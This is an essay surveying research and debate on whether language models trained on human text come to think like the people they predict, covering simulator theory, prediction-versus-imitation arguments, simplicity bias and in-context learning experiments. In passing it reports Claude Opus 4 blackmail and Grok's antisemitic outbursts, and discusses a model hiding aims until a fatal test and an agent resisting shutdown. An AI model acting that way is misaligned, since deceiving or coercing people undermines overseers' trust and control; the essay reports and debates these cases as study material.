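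Janus compared the trained network to the laws of physics, which govern a student sitting an exam but don't themselves pass or fail it. The network is likewise a rule that gives probabilities for the next token of any text. A computer uses these probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text and applies the rule again, gradually producing a story or an argument. Janus used the word "simulacra" for the things simulated this way, which include rooms and storms as well as personas, the real or invented characters whose words a model can generate. Goals belong to the personas, and the same rule can produce both a villain and the detective hunting him. Andreas had similarly seen no reason to expect that a network trained on people who disagree would have a single belief of its own about any question, rather than beliefs for whichever individuals it is modelling.

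Janus also argued against treating a base model as an agent that wants to predict well. Such an agent might steer a conversation towards predictable topics or resist being switched off. Janus saw no reason to expect either from a base model, because during pretraining it only predicts tokens in existing text and is never rewarded for the effects of its own output.

A critic who writes as habryka thought that the word "simulator" implied more than this. He took simulating a system to mean working out how it changes from one moment to the next and then stepping it forward. He doubted that language models predict people in this way, because much of human text is hard to produce by simulating human-like minds. His best example is a web page that shows a hash (a scrambled version of some text) followed by the text itself. Whoever made the page started with the text, scrambled it and pasted the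 two in reverse order. Simulating those steps doesn't help a predictor that sees the hash first and would have to undo the scrambling to predict the text. Yudkowsky had used the same example to argue that predicting a writer can take more intelligence than writing.

Habryka added that even people don't imitate one another by simulation alone. An actor reads about the film's period and notices which scenes will be hard to play. If the character has to solve a problem, the actor may solve it with his own knowledge and then work out how the character might have reached the answer. The actor has the human machinery that empathic modelling needs, but still relies partly on research and planning. If a network also mixes methods, the question of whether it models people empathically may have no single answer.

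Defenders replied that habryka was attacking a claim janus had not made. On their reading, the simulation is the text itself, growing one token at a time, and the theory makes almost no claim about how the network computes each token. Janus later agreed that the essay's points were mostly obvious and uncontroversial. Habryka then asked what the theory predicted. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play chess, also steps a game forward move by move. One defender answered that nobody can give AlphaZero the first twenty moves of a Magnus Carlsen game and have it continue in his style. Another offered the rule of thumb that a base model will continue a text the way the real-world process most likely to have produced it would. Habryka thought this merely restated the training task.

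The defenders have the better reading of the theory, but on that reading it implies only that a base model's output is human-like. This is compatible with empathic modelling, an outside theory of people, or a mixture of the two. Habryka had also met readers who thought the theory meant that language models could never surpass people because they only simulated them. Models had already surpassed people at some of the tasks in question.

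### Two proofs from 2025

Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, ask whether a model trained to predict one token at a time can still go wrong over longer stretches of text. They consider a test that takes the k tokens after an opening and outputs 0 or 1. For example, it might output 1 if a ten-token passage mixes British and American words. If it outputs 1 for 2% of human passages and 12% of the model's continuations of the same openings, its advantage is 0.10.

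They prove that minimizing log loss can produce a network whose output no test up to a chosen size can tell from the training text with an advantage at or above a chosen limit. The size of the network depends on the length of the passage and the size of the tests, but not on the length of the document. The proof turns any successful test into a better predictor. If a test has advantage α on passages of k tokens, someone could multiply the model's probability for each passage the test marks with a 1 by e^(−α), then rescale the results. This lowers the loss by at least α²/4k per token, which for an advantage of 0.10 over ten tokens is about 0.0004 bits. So if a somewhat larger network, with room for such a correction, cannot lower the loss by that much, no such test exists, and nobody has to search for one to establish this.

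Within those limits, the guarantee covers any test for a consistent dialect, a steady mood or a character who acts on something he couldn't know, but it assumes that training finds the best network of a given size, which real training may not do. The proof is also for recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time and update a running state, and most current language models have a different design. The proof limits only the network's size, and the time needed for each prediction can grow exponentially with the length of the passage.

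For some texts, this extra work seems unavoidable. Cao and Vempala consider documents that state a large number and then its two prime factors. A program can write these quickly by choosing two primes and multiplying them. A predictor is given the product first and has to factor it, which cryptographers commonly assume no fast algorithm can do for large enough numbers. On that assumption, every fast next-token model fails on almost all such documents once the numbers are long enough. This strengthens habryka's point about the hash, since copying the writer's steps in order would not produce the right prediction. A milder case is a detective novelist who chooses the murderer first and then plants the clues. A predictor that reads the clues first has to work out who the murderer is, which the novelist never had to do.

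Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, studied what such a predictor contains. They assume that hidden concepts, each with a limited set of possible values, generate both the text so far, x, and the next token. A network computes the probability of each token by comparing its final activations, f(x), with a stored list of numbers for that token. Setting these probabilities equal to the true ones, for enough different tokens, gives a set of equations that can be solved for f(x):

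f(x) ≈ A · [log P(c | x)] + b

The bracket contains the log posterior probability of every combination c of concept values, and A and b are the same for all texts. If one of the concepts is whether the writer is a nurse, the probability that they are one is part of this mixture, and a simple probe may be able to read it. That would help explain why probes like Andreas's work so well.

The result holds only under several conditions. The network must predict perfectly, and its stored lists must be varied enough to use every direction in which its activations can differ. Changing the next token must also have little effect on which concepts are likely. The most important condition for writers is that the text and the next token together almost determine the hidden concepts. In the nurse example, the probability after "shift" is only 0.53, but the approximation requires it to be close to 1. A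 long memoir might bring it near that level, but a short message usually would not.

Liu and colleagues could not test the theorem directly, because nobody knows the true hidden concepts behind real text, so they tested a consequence of it. For 27 concepts, they used pairs of examples that differ in one respect, as "man" and "woman" differ in gender. In several families of models, the direction between the two members of a pair roughly matched the direction that a classifier had learned for the same concept, and matched the directions for other concepts less well. Some match was likely anyway, since both directions came from the same pairs. The experiment also reveals little about writers. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026), which uses the same model of text, gives topic, sentiment, syntactic role and tense as examples of concepts, and only sentiment is plainly a fact about the person writing.

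Neither theorem implies that a network predicts people by a human process. The first is about text, and the second is about the probabilities a network represents, however it computes them. A person might guess that the writer is a nurse by remembering her own night shifts, while the calculation above took a few multiplications. Even a perfect predictor's representations can vary where the second theorem's conditions fail. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) points out that such a predictor's internal state can change, without affecting the loss, in any direction that the final step does not use. Liu and colleagues rule out such directions by assumption, but only for the final activations. If a network imagines a nurse or applies a theory about nurses, it would do so mostly in the earlier layers, which their theorem does not limit in this way.

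## The argument that predicting people does not produce a human-like mind, 2023 to 2025

In April 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, Yudkowsky (2023) argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that a language model could become more capable than the people who wrote its training text. Some engineers at the time believed this was impossible because the model was only learning to imitate those people. Yudkowsky also concluded that such a model would probably not think the way people do.

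Most of the essay consists of examples. The argument behind them has five steps:

1. Some text records things that its writers did not have to predict. A list may print the product of two primes before the primes themselves, for instance.
2. Predicting such text can therefore take more ability than writing it did.
3. So predicting all the text on the internet is a different task from being any of its writers, and a harder one.
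4. A system trained on a different and harder task will probably solve it by thinking differently.
5. A language model therefore probably doesn't think the way people do.

Steps 1 to 3 describe the training task, and steps 4 and 5 describe the network it produces. Most of the later dispute is about whether facts about the task can support conclusions about the network.

### A task with no human ceiling

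Few documents print a product before its factors, or a hash before the text it came from, but Yudkowsky also gave more ordinary examples. A scientist copies a result from a screen, while a predictor has to guess it from the description of the experiment. A reporter knows what happened that day before writing the first sentence. A person may spend an hour writing a rap verse, but a network has to predict each word in a fixed number of steps.

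Even nonsense can be hard to predict. A person asked to make up random words might say "morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo" with hardly any thought. If a predictor, given the first three words, assigned "mongo" a probability of 20%, its log loss on that word would be 2.3 bits. At a probability of one in a million, the loss would be about 20 bits. To reach 20%, a predictor would need an extraordinary amount of information about the speaker. Yudkowsky's point was that the loss keeps rewarding improvement long after the predictor has become as intelligent as the speaker. He wasn't claiming that any model could reach 20%.

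In the discussion under the essay, a commenter called titotal argued that a network trained only on human chess games would focus on predicting what Magnus Carlsen would play, and would still lose to Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human. Tom Shlomi replied that texts often state an outcome before the events that led to it. If the game records name the winner first, someone could prompt the network with a record that says White won, and a good enough network might then play White at a superhuman level.

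That probably overstates the effect. Suppose a player chooses a strong move half the time and a weak one half the time, and wins 60% of games after the strong move and 40% after the weak one. Among the games the player won, the strong move appears 60% of the time:

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6

This is better play, though hardly superhuman. But to arrive at 0.6, the network must learn which move wins more often, something the player may not have known. So the example still supports Yudkowsky's claim that prediction can require knowledge the writer lacked.

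Few of his critics disputed this part. It is an argument about the task, so no observation of a trained network could refute it. Cao and Vempala's later result on factoring makes one of its examples precise. A fast way to factor large numbers would remove only that example.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed that performance on the task is not capped at human ability but thought the task's difficulty revealed little about GPT-4. He compared it to a game of rock paper scissors in which each player sees an encrypted version of the other's move in advance. Playing perfectly would require breaking the encryption, which is in a sense harder than proving Fermat's last theorem, but a player who ignores the message still wins a third of the time. The difficulty of perfect play is no evidence that this player can break codes, and GPT-4 was likewise far from predicting text perfectly.

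### From the task to the thinking

Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, replied to Yudkowsky the next day. He accepted that learning to predict text need not stop at human ability, but denied that a harder task implies a different way of thinking. He argued that part of what a human brain does is predict its next sensory input. With unlimited resources, that task is as hard as predicting the internet, because both involve understanding everything in the universe that can be understood. Physicists looking for the Higgs boson, for example, had to predict the combined results of a vast number of particle collisions. If both tasks are unlimited, their difficulty can't explain why one system would think like a person and the other wouldn't.

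Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* also compares the two, saying that people predict their next sense impression at the same level that an AI predicts the next token. This removes one reason to expect AI and human minds to differ, without giving a reason to expect them to be similar. Octopuses presumably predict their sense impressions too, and few people would conclude that they think like humans.

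Kulveit thought the real differences between a brain and a network were in what each has to predict, how it is built and what limits it works under. Neither can predict everything, so each has to use its resources where they reduce error most. Depending on the limits, the method that needs the fewest resources might be to think as a person would, or something quite different. What the loss would ideally reward is a poor guide to how a system thinks, just as the difficulty of predicting lottery numbers reveals little about how the people who try it think.

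Kulveit and Yudkowsky also disagreed about human error. Yudkowsky had pointed out that a network can learn to predict people's mistakes without becoming equally prone to them. Kulveit replied that a limited system would not learn to predict random slips, because that would take an absurd amount of effort. But he thought the simplest way to predict systematic mistakes would often be to run the process that produced them.

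A pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column will say that 52 − 38 is 26. One way to predict the pupil's answer to 71 − 46 is to do the same. Since 6 − 1 is 5 and 7 − 4 is 3, the prediction is 35. Another way is to work out the correct answer, 25, and add twice the amount by which the lower units digit exceeds the upper one. This adds 2 × 5, which also gives 35. The two methods give the same answer to every such problem, so they have the same log loss, but only the first resembles what the pupil does.

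The first method also looks simpler, as Kulveit would expect. But a network that used it needn't become bad at subtraction, since it could apply the pupil's procedure only when predicting the pupil and subtract correctly everywhere else. So Kulveit can be right about how the prediction works even if Yudkowsky is right that predicting an error doesn't make the predictor error-prone.

Yudkowsky answered that he had only meant to rebut people who thought that imitation limits a model to human ability. Kulveit did agree that being an actual human is not enough to solve the training task. But *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* ends by saying that human-like thinking would be surprising, and a later reviewer objected to the gap between that conclusion and the essay's examples. The reviewer wrote that the title is a claim about what the networks are, while the examples show only that their training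 task is a prediction task. The reviewer added that a task being harder is little evidence of different thinking, and that what matters is whether the task is different. That seems right, since people do long and short multiplications in the same way even though the long ones are harder.

Inferring how a network thinks from the task it was trained on is therefore an empirical bet. The bet would begin to look doubtful if researchers found that a network that predicted the pupil well also subtracted the smaller digit from the larger in each column, and then found similar matches between networks and people for many other habits of thought.

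### Copying the steps that people write down

Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that language models probably think in ways very unlike people. But he asked whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a person would say, or does that thinking by predicting what a person would say. The training loss does not settle this question.

Christiano suggested comparing two ways a model can predict how a news story will turn out. It can predict the outcome directly, or it can predict the written reasoning of a person who thinks the story through step by step. If the written reasoning leads to a better answer, part of the model's ability comes from steps it learned from people, and those steps work for the model for the same reasons they work for people. Christiano expected each method to do better in some respects, because a model also knows things about news stories that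 people don't. A model close to perfect prediction would gain almost nothing from copying the steps, but he expected AI to transform the world well before any model got that far.

On this view, a model could reason like a human over a page of text, where each sentence is a step a person might take, even if the calculation behind each word is nothing like a person's. If a model answers better after writing out its reasoning, that is only partial evidence of a human-like process, because writing also gives the network more calculation before it answers. One check would be to have the model write the same number of meaningless words instead. If its answers improved just as much, the human-like steps would not explain the improvement.

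Christiano's question is also easiest to ask about a model trained only on human text. The reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* noted in 2024 that developers were already adding machine-generated data and other kinds of training. A model that has learned through reinforcement which written steps lead to correct answers may use steps that no person has written.

### The actress in the bar

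In 2023, Yudkowsky briefly compared a predictor to an actress who plays someone's mistakes without being as mistaken herself. *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, the supplement to his 2025 book with Soares, expands this comparison into a longer argument. In it, an excellent actress learns to predict all the drunks in a bar. She stands for a language model, which training rewards for predicting what each particular writer says next, so she has to learn each drunk individually rather than an average drunk.

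Now someone keeps adjusting her brain to improve her predictions. An adjustment that made her drunk would also make her thinking sloppy. She might confuse a drunk Alice with a drunk Carol and predict less accurately, so the person would learn to avoid that adjustment. Similarly, a network that became disordered while learning to predict accounts of psychedelic trips might predict that someone writing in English would switch to Chinese.

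The sum over possible writers gives a rough idea of the cost. Say the network is 60% sure that Alice is speaking and 40% sure that it is Carol. After "I love", drunk Alice says "you" half the time, and drunk Carol says it one time in ten. The best probability for "you" is

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34

and the average loss on whether the next word is "you" is about 0.92 bits. A network that simply turned into Alice would give "you" a probability of 0.5 and lose 1 bit on average. Alice never has to consider whether she might be Carol, but her predictor does.

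This is a good argument that the network as a whole won't take on the state of one of the people it predicts. But part of the network could still work much as drunk Alice does, while other parts determine how much weight she gets. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this, writing that the actress might develop parts of her brain that are good at acting drunk, and that even where simulation is the best way to predict something, it doesn't usually leak out and change the predictor. So the argument is mainly that the simulation stays contained. Whether a network predicts people empathically depends on how the contained part works, and the story of the actress doesn't settle that.

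Researchers could test whether a model confines a character's impairment to that character by having it write a scene in which a sober barman adds up the bill for an increasingly drunk customer. If the barman's sums got worse as the customer drank, and nothing in the story called for it, the customer's drunkenness would be affecting how the model wrote the barman.

A network also differs from an actress in that it starts with random weights, while she already has a mind when she first learns to play a drunk. In *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a 2024 dialogue by Zack M. Davis, the optimist Simplicia raises this with the pessimist Doomimir. Doomimir argues that there is no reason for a model of a nice person inside an AI to end up controlling the AI, just as an employee's beliefs about what the boss wants don't take over the employee's brain. Simplicia answers that this assumes an agent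 who existed first and then acquired a model of people. She thinks a language model has no such agent, because the model of people is all there is. Doomimir replies that this is true only for now, since more powerful systems will search for ways to reach goals and will need goals to guide the search.

A commenter on *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes*, an earlier dialogue by Davis, had made a similar objection to the actress. The commenter saw no evidence that anything inside GPT-4 had goals apart from those of its characters, and thought the intelligence gained since GPT-2 had gone straight into prediction. Another commenter replied that some prediction problems call for an agent. For example, the best way to predict a password from its hash might be to pay its owner five dollars to reveal it. But a network in pretraining can't do that, because it has to give its probabilities at once.

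The objection that a language model has no self behind its characters weakens the comparison to a sober actor playing a drunk, but it doesn't show that the model works like a human mind. A weather program has no self behind its forecasts either, and it doesn't work like a storm.

Simplicia also thinks the story proves too much. If predicting drunk talk doesn't involve being drunk, then predicting the answers to sums on a clock face, where 9 + 6 is 3, shouldn't involve doing clock arithmetic. Yet small networks trained on such sums do learn clock arithmetic. Some place the numbers around a circle and use trigonometry to get the answer. Others, with a slightly different design, use the midpoint between the two numbers. Pairs that add to 6 on a clock, such as 2 and 4 or 10 and 8, all have their midpoints on the line between 3 and 9, so the line identifies the answer.

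Doomimir replies that clock arithmetic requires only knowing how to do it, whereas predicting a drunk requires everything the drunk knows and everything the predictor knows as well. The example also helps him in a way he doesn't mention, because the data determined the networks' answers but not their method. The networks learned real procedures for the task, but different designs learned different ones, and neither adds the numbers and subtracts 12, as most people would.

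### No human brain to start from

*Won’t LLMs be like the humans in the data they’re trained on?* also argues that a network wouldn't predict anger by partly becoming angry, as people do, because it has no human brain to use as a template.

*Human Values Are Contingent*, another supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests how people came to predict one another this way. Our ancestors needed to know who was about to betray them, and the easiest way to find out was to think as the other person would. That thinking was never fully separate from their own feelings, which may be why people wince when a rock lands on someone else's toe. Yudkowsky and Soares call this a guess and say the true history is probably more complicated. A network has no body or nerves to help it imagine that pain. It also can't use its own sense of humor to work out what people find funny, because it has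 none at the start of training.

A language model's initial random weights resemble nobody's brain, but training on human text changes them, so the trained weights might resemble one. Nearly all the people in that text forget things, want some things more than others and resent unfair blame. A network could learn these patterns once and adjust them for each writer, which should take much less description than modeling each writer from scratch. It would then have a template of a person, learned from data rather than inherited as it is in people.

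Yudkowsky had given a partial answer to this in 2023. Someone who chips a handaxe from flint has to predict how the stone will behave, but isn't mostly something that behaves like a handaxe, plus a small part that picks which handaxe to be. He guessed that a very good predictor of people wouldn't be a general-purpose person plus a small part that picks which person to be, because working out exactly who is speaking is harder than speaking. Christiano agreed that this would probably be a bad description of GPT, even if much of its ability came from copying how people think.

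The point about identifying the speaker is good, and it means that a template could be only part of the machinery. The comparison with flint is weaker. A brain can't break like flint, so the toolmaker could never have copied the stone. But human thinking is at least partly computation, and a network can carry out computation.

A learned template might still be a theory of people that lists what usually makes them angry, with nothing in the network that works as anger does. It might also come to do more than predict. Post-training might build an assistant out of the template, and the assistant's own reactions would then use the mechanisms the network had learned for predicting other people. This would be close to empathic modelling, in which people use reactions they already have to predict others, but the network would have learned the prediction first.

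So the claim that a network stays unlike the people it predicts is also an empirical prediction. Evidence against it would be a single representation of anger that the network uses for many different characters and that also changes what the assistant does. Researchers have since looked for such a representation. The claim would be supported if the network had separate machinery for each kind of writer, or if its representation of anger never affected the assistant's own choices.

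The supplement to the 2025 book also argues that, in prediction of any kind, efficient reasoning about a complicated and uncertain event rarely involves a detailed copy of the event, because the reasoner usually has to keep several possibilities open. One commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* had given a simple example. After seeing a roomful of toddlers cry at *Bambi*, a machine could probably predict that they would cry at other films in which a parent dies, without feeling sad itself.

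This general rule has a large exception. Weather forecasters run detailed simulations, and they keep several possibilities open by running them many times from slightly different starting conditions. The toddlers are also an easy case. A rule about dead parents would be less useful for predicting how a particular widow replies to a letter from her husband's brother. For language models, the evidence against the general rule would be internal states that pass through the stages of a person's reaction in order, from noticing the insult to feeling hurt to wanting to hit back, before the network predicts the reply.

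### Whether the argument makes predictions

In Davis's dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, Simplicia asks what the story of the actress predicts. She argues that if the model has aims its characters don't share, its behaviour should reveal the difference under some conditions. Doomimir answers that the difference may not show up until the test is fatal, just as a con man who returns a borrowed $5 may only be hoping to borrow more.

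Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make the same complaint about the whole of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They work at Mechanize, an AI company whose critics have told them that their work will destroy the world. The book's online material lists six kinds of behaviour as signs of "alien drives", including blackmail by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and antisemitic outbursts from the chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that every item on the list is distinctly human, and point out that Hitler was a person.

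They also object to the book's argument that friendly behaviour is weak evidence because developers trained the models to be friendly. By that standard, they argue, a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone.

This list supports neither side's conclusion. An antisemitic rant resembles what a human would write, but a network with an outside theory of bigots could write one as easily as a network that worked like a bigot. The comparison with the colleague has a similar weakness. People trust the colleague who brings cookies partly because they know the colleague has a human brain, but the dispute is about what kind of mind a language model has.

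The demand for predictions is fair, however, because the claim that training on human text doesn't produce human-like machinery applies to existing networks, whose activations researchers can record and change. One commenter on the essay by Barnett and colleagues defended purely logical arguments on the grounds that some dangerous behaviour may appear only in much more capable systems. That may be true of a plot against humanity, but it doesn't prevent researchers from testing this claim now.

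## What simplicity favours when the text comes from many kinds of people

Using one template of a person for all writers makes a model's description shorter, but that matters only if networks favour short descriptions. The log loss depends only on how good the predictions are, not on how long they take to describe, so any preference for simplicity has to come from how networks are built and trained.

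### Networks prefer simple functions

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) found this bias in untrained networks. Their network took seven binary inputs and gave one binary output. Seven binary inputs can be set in 128 ways, so there are 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, possible functions. They set the weights at random, recorded which function the network computed, and repeated this up to ten billion times.

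If all functions were equally likely, the same one would almost certainly never have come up twice. In fact some came up again and again, and all the frequent ones had outputs that a standard compression method could shorten a great deal. The curve that fitted the counts implies that the most likely function comes up about once in 89 tries, and that the most and least likely functions differ in probability by about 39 orders of magnitude. The probabilities also stayed below a limit that falls exponentially with complexity:

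P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here K(f) is the estimated complexity of the function f, and a and b are the same for all functions. When a is close to 1, this has the same form as the simplicity prior.

Valle Pérez and colleagues argued that simple functions take up much more of the space of possible weights than complex ones, so training is more likely to find them, although it doesn't pick weights at random.

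*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) tested this by weakening the preference for simple functions, which can be done in one type of network by choosing the starting weights from a wider range. The researchers trained a normal and a weakened network on 64 of the 128 inputs until neither made any mistakes, then tested them on the other 64. The weakened network did much worse than the normal one when the correct function was simple, and both did badly when it was very complex.

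A preference for simplicity has to be very strong to have this effect, because complex functions are so numerous. Each extra bit of complexity roughly doubles the number of functions. In the normal network, each extra bit also roughly halves the probability of each function, so the two changes roughly cancel. In the weakened network, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but there were so many complex ones that training usually found a function more complex than the correct one.

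Language models show a similar preference. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) generated number sequences from short formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15 from (2 + i) × i. The probability that GPT-3 gave a sequence fell exponentially with the length of the shortest formula for it, and larger versions of GPT-3 gave simple sequences more probability than smaller versions did. Versions of GPT-2 with random weights also produced repetitive sequences far more often than chance would, so part of the preference exists before a network has seen any text.

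### Why the shortest program is not the simplest network

Solomonoff induction is the ideal predictor with a simplicity prior. It considers every program that could have produced the text so far, weights each by that prior, and averages their predictions. No computer can do this exactly, but some researchers have argued that language models approximate it.

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, tested 26 language models against a small version of the ideal. They listed 177,591 simple programs that produce sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2, and weighted them by length. They also used a basic statistical code that only tracks how often each digit has appeared. If a mixture of predictors gives this code a weight of 0.10, the mixture's probability for any sequence is at least a tenth of the code's.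 Its total log loss can therefore exceed the code's by at most

log₂(1 / 0.10) ≈ 3.32 bits

All 26 models exceeded this limit within 24 digits. On each model's worst sequence, the best model fell 4.5 bits behind the code, the median model 36.5 bits and the worst model 128 bits. This rules out only one particular mixture, because a mixture that gave the code less weight could fall further behind. Over 256 digits, the three models nearest the limit settled at 7 to 13 bits behind, as such a mixture would, while three others kept falling further behind. Neither size nor post-training clearly brought the models closer to the ideal.

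Strings of three digits are also very unlike the text these models learned from. In an informal one-week experiment, GPT-2 models predicted the output of random short programs much better than simple statistical methods did, although larger versions were not consistently better. So language models favour simple patterns, but the evidence doesn't show that they weigh explanations as Solomonoff induction would.

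One reason to expect a difference is that Solomonoff induction ignores running time, while a standard language model does a limited amount of calculation for each token. Goldblum and colleagues point out that this limit prevents such networks from carrying out many simple algorithms. The shortest program that produces the internet might consist of the laws of physics, a starting state for the universe and directions for finding Earth. No network could run such a program. In an online debate about whether networks think like people, one participant said that Solomonoff induction would recreate actual human brains in this way, and another replied that this is nothing like how people represent one another. Both are right, because the program would contain people who think in human ways but wouldn't itself be much like a person.

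A network can, however, store a huge number of facts in its weights and look them up quickly. Its simplicity bias therefore penalises long lists less, and long calculations more, than a preference for the shortest program would. This is some reason to doubt that a network copies human thought step by step.

The simplest pattern that fits the text may be a shortcut. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that when a very simple solution seems to work on a hard problem, it probably relies on a superficial feature that will fail in new conditions. For example, a network might learn that angry letters contain capitals and exclamation marks, and then miss the anger in a letter that begins "I note with interest". Training text with enough polite but furious letters would penalise that shortcut, so the variety of the text matters as well as the simplicity of the pattern.

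### Counting the bits

This example uses invented numbers to show how variety and simplicity interact. Suppose for now that three ways of modelling authors predict equally well. The first uses a separate model for each author, which takes 10,000 bits per author. The second uses a shared template that works the way people do, which takes 1,000,000 bits, plus 500 per author to describe how that author differs from it. The third uses a shared template that works in some inhuman way, which takes 800,000 bits, plus 520 per author.

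| Authors | Separate models | Human-like template | Inhuman template |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 1,005,000 | 805,200 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,050,000 | 852,000 |
| 1,000 | 10,000,000 | 1,500,000 | 1,320,000 |
| 10,000 | 100,000,000 | 6,000,000 | 6,000,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000,000,000 | 501,000,000 | 520,800,000 |

The human-like template takes fewer total bits than separate models once there are more than about 105 authors, because 1,000,000 / (10,000 − 500) ≈ 105. The inhuman template does so at about 84. It also takes fewer bits than the human-like template until there are 10,000 authors, when the 20 bits the human-like template saves on each author make up for its 200,000 extra bits.

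So variety in the text favours some shared template, but it favours a human-like one only if that template describes each author in fewer bits than an inhuman one does. If the figures per author were reversed, with 520 bits for the human-like template and 500 for the inhuman one, simplicity would favour the inhuman template for any number of authors.

A real network doesn't keep a file on every author. It mostly works out what kind of person is writing from the text so far, and the bits per author turn up in the log loss instead. If a template describes an author in 500 bits, a predictor can give that author a prior probability of 2^(−500). The sum over possible writers is then at least 2^(−500) times the probability that this author's own model gives the text, so

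loss without knowing the author ≤ loss knowing the author + 500 bits

The same reasoning gave the limit of 3.32 bits. In a short message, a predictor loses far less than 500 bits this way, because most of what distinguishes one author from another doesn't appear in so little text.

The templates may also differ in how well they predict. If each author wrote 50,000 tokens and the inhuman template saved a thousandth of a bit per token, it would save 50 bits per author. That is more than the 20 extra bits needed to describe it, so it would be favoured at every size.

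A human-like template could describe individuals briefly, but so could an outside theory. For example, a widow may sleep badly, snap at her sister and be unable to listen to the radio. If the template contains something that works like grief, one setting accounts for all three. An outside theory could instead have a variable called "grief" and a list of its effects. It would need the list only once, so its description of each widow would be just as short.

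The human-like template would have a larger advantage with unusual combinations of traits. Suppose the widow is also relieved, because her husband was ill for years, and ashamed of being relieved. A process that works like a person's could produce her reaction by combining these feelings, while an outside theory might need a separate rule for how relief changes grief. Twenty traits form 190 pairs, and many more groups of three or four. Nobody knows how well a good outside theory could predict such combinations from a few general rules, and whether the human-like template is simpler depends on that.

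The same arithmetic applies to post-training. Once a network has a template for people, an assistant can be one more character, which takes a few hundred bits to specify. Marks and colleagues make this argument without the numbers. They expect training to reuse the machinery for modelling personas, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. They add that networks have learned to play Go by reinforcement learning with no human examples, so a network can learn to pursue a goal without building on a persona. Their argument implies that reuse is more likely when a template already exists, but it applies equally to human-like and inhuman templates.

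### Experiments with varied data

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) tested part of this in networks small enough to compare with an exact solution. Each training task had a hidden list of eight numbers. An example consisted of eight input numbers and one output. To get the output, the researchers multiplied each input by the matching hidden number, summed the results and added random noise. After seeing up to 16 examples, the network had to predict the next output.

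The hidden list is a little like an author, since the network never sees it and has to infer it from the examples it produces. The network can do this well in two ways. A memorising method compares the examples with every list from training and averages the predictions of those that fit. This is the sum over possible writers, restricted to writers in the training text. A general method estimates the list's eight numbers directly from the examples, so it also works for new lists.

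With up to about 64 lists in training, the networks behaved like the memorising method and did badly on new lists. They moved towards the general method as the number of lists grew, with the turning point between 16,384 and 32,768. More training examples per list pushed networks below that point towards memorising, but pushed networks above it towards the general method, even though memorising would have given them a lower training loss. Larger networks needed more lists before they generalised, and networks trained with a stronger penalty on large weights needed fewer. These results are what one would expect if the networks generalise when memorising would make them too complex.

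*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) turns that explanation into a formula. It treats training as a choice between the two methods, based on how well each predicts and how complex it is. With three adjustable numbers, the formula almost perfectly predicted the outputs of networks throughout training on three kinds of task. It also explained why some networks first generalise and later switch to memorising. Networks favour the general method early because it is simpler. As examples accumulate, the memorising method's better predictions eventually outweigh its extra complexity, just as it took many lunches to justify adding the rule about rain and soup. A language model might likewise come to memorise a few often-reprinted authors while using a shared template for everybody else.

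More varied data can prevent this switch. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) proposes that above a critical level of diversity, a network never switches to memorising, however long it trains. Two ways of estimating that level gave consistent answers. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), a simplified network trained on 10 tasks got worse at new tasks as training went on, while one trained on 100 kept improving.

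Variety depends on how widely the tasks are spread as well as how many there are. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) varied both. Each task had a direction, and networks trained on many tasks pointing roughly the same way could handle new tasks within that range. But networks failed on tasks pointing almost the opposite way until the training directions spread to about 120 degrees. Similarly, a network trained on a million authors from one country might learn to predict the next author from that country but learn little about anyone else.

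All these experiments compare a shared method with separate memories. None compares a method that works like the source of the data with one that doesn't. The program that made Raventós and colleagues' data started with the hidden numbers and multiplied to get the outputs. A network using the general method has to work backwards from the outputs to the hidden numbers, which the program never did. Variety in the data pushed the networks towards a better method of inference, but not towards copying the process that produced the data.

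### A player who is better than all the players

Variety can also make a model's output unlike that of any one person. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict the moves in human chess games from the website Lichess, leaving out all games by players above a certain rating. The networks saw only the moves and results, without a board or the rules. One network trained on players rated up to 1000 and another trained on players rated up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500.

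They did so only at a low temperature. Temperature controls how strongly a program favours the most likely token when it generates text or moves. At a temperature of 1, the program picks each option with the probability the model gives it, and near 0 it almost always picks the most likely one.

Suppose three players each find the best move 40% of the time and otherwise play a favourite bad move, which is different for each of them. Across all their games, the best move has a probability of 40% and each bad move 20%. A model that chooses moves with these probabilities is no better than the players, since it plays the best move 40% of the time, but a model that always picks the likeliest move plays the best one every time. Picking the likeliest move is in effect a vote among the players, and the best move wins because they each make a different mistake.

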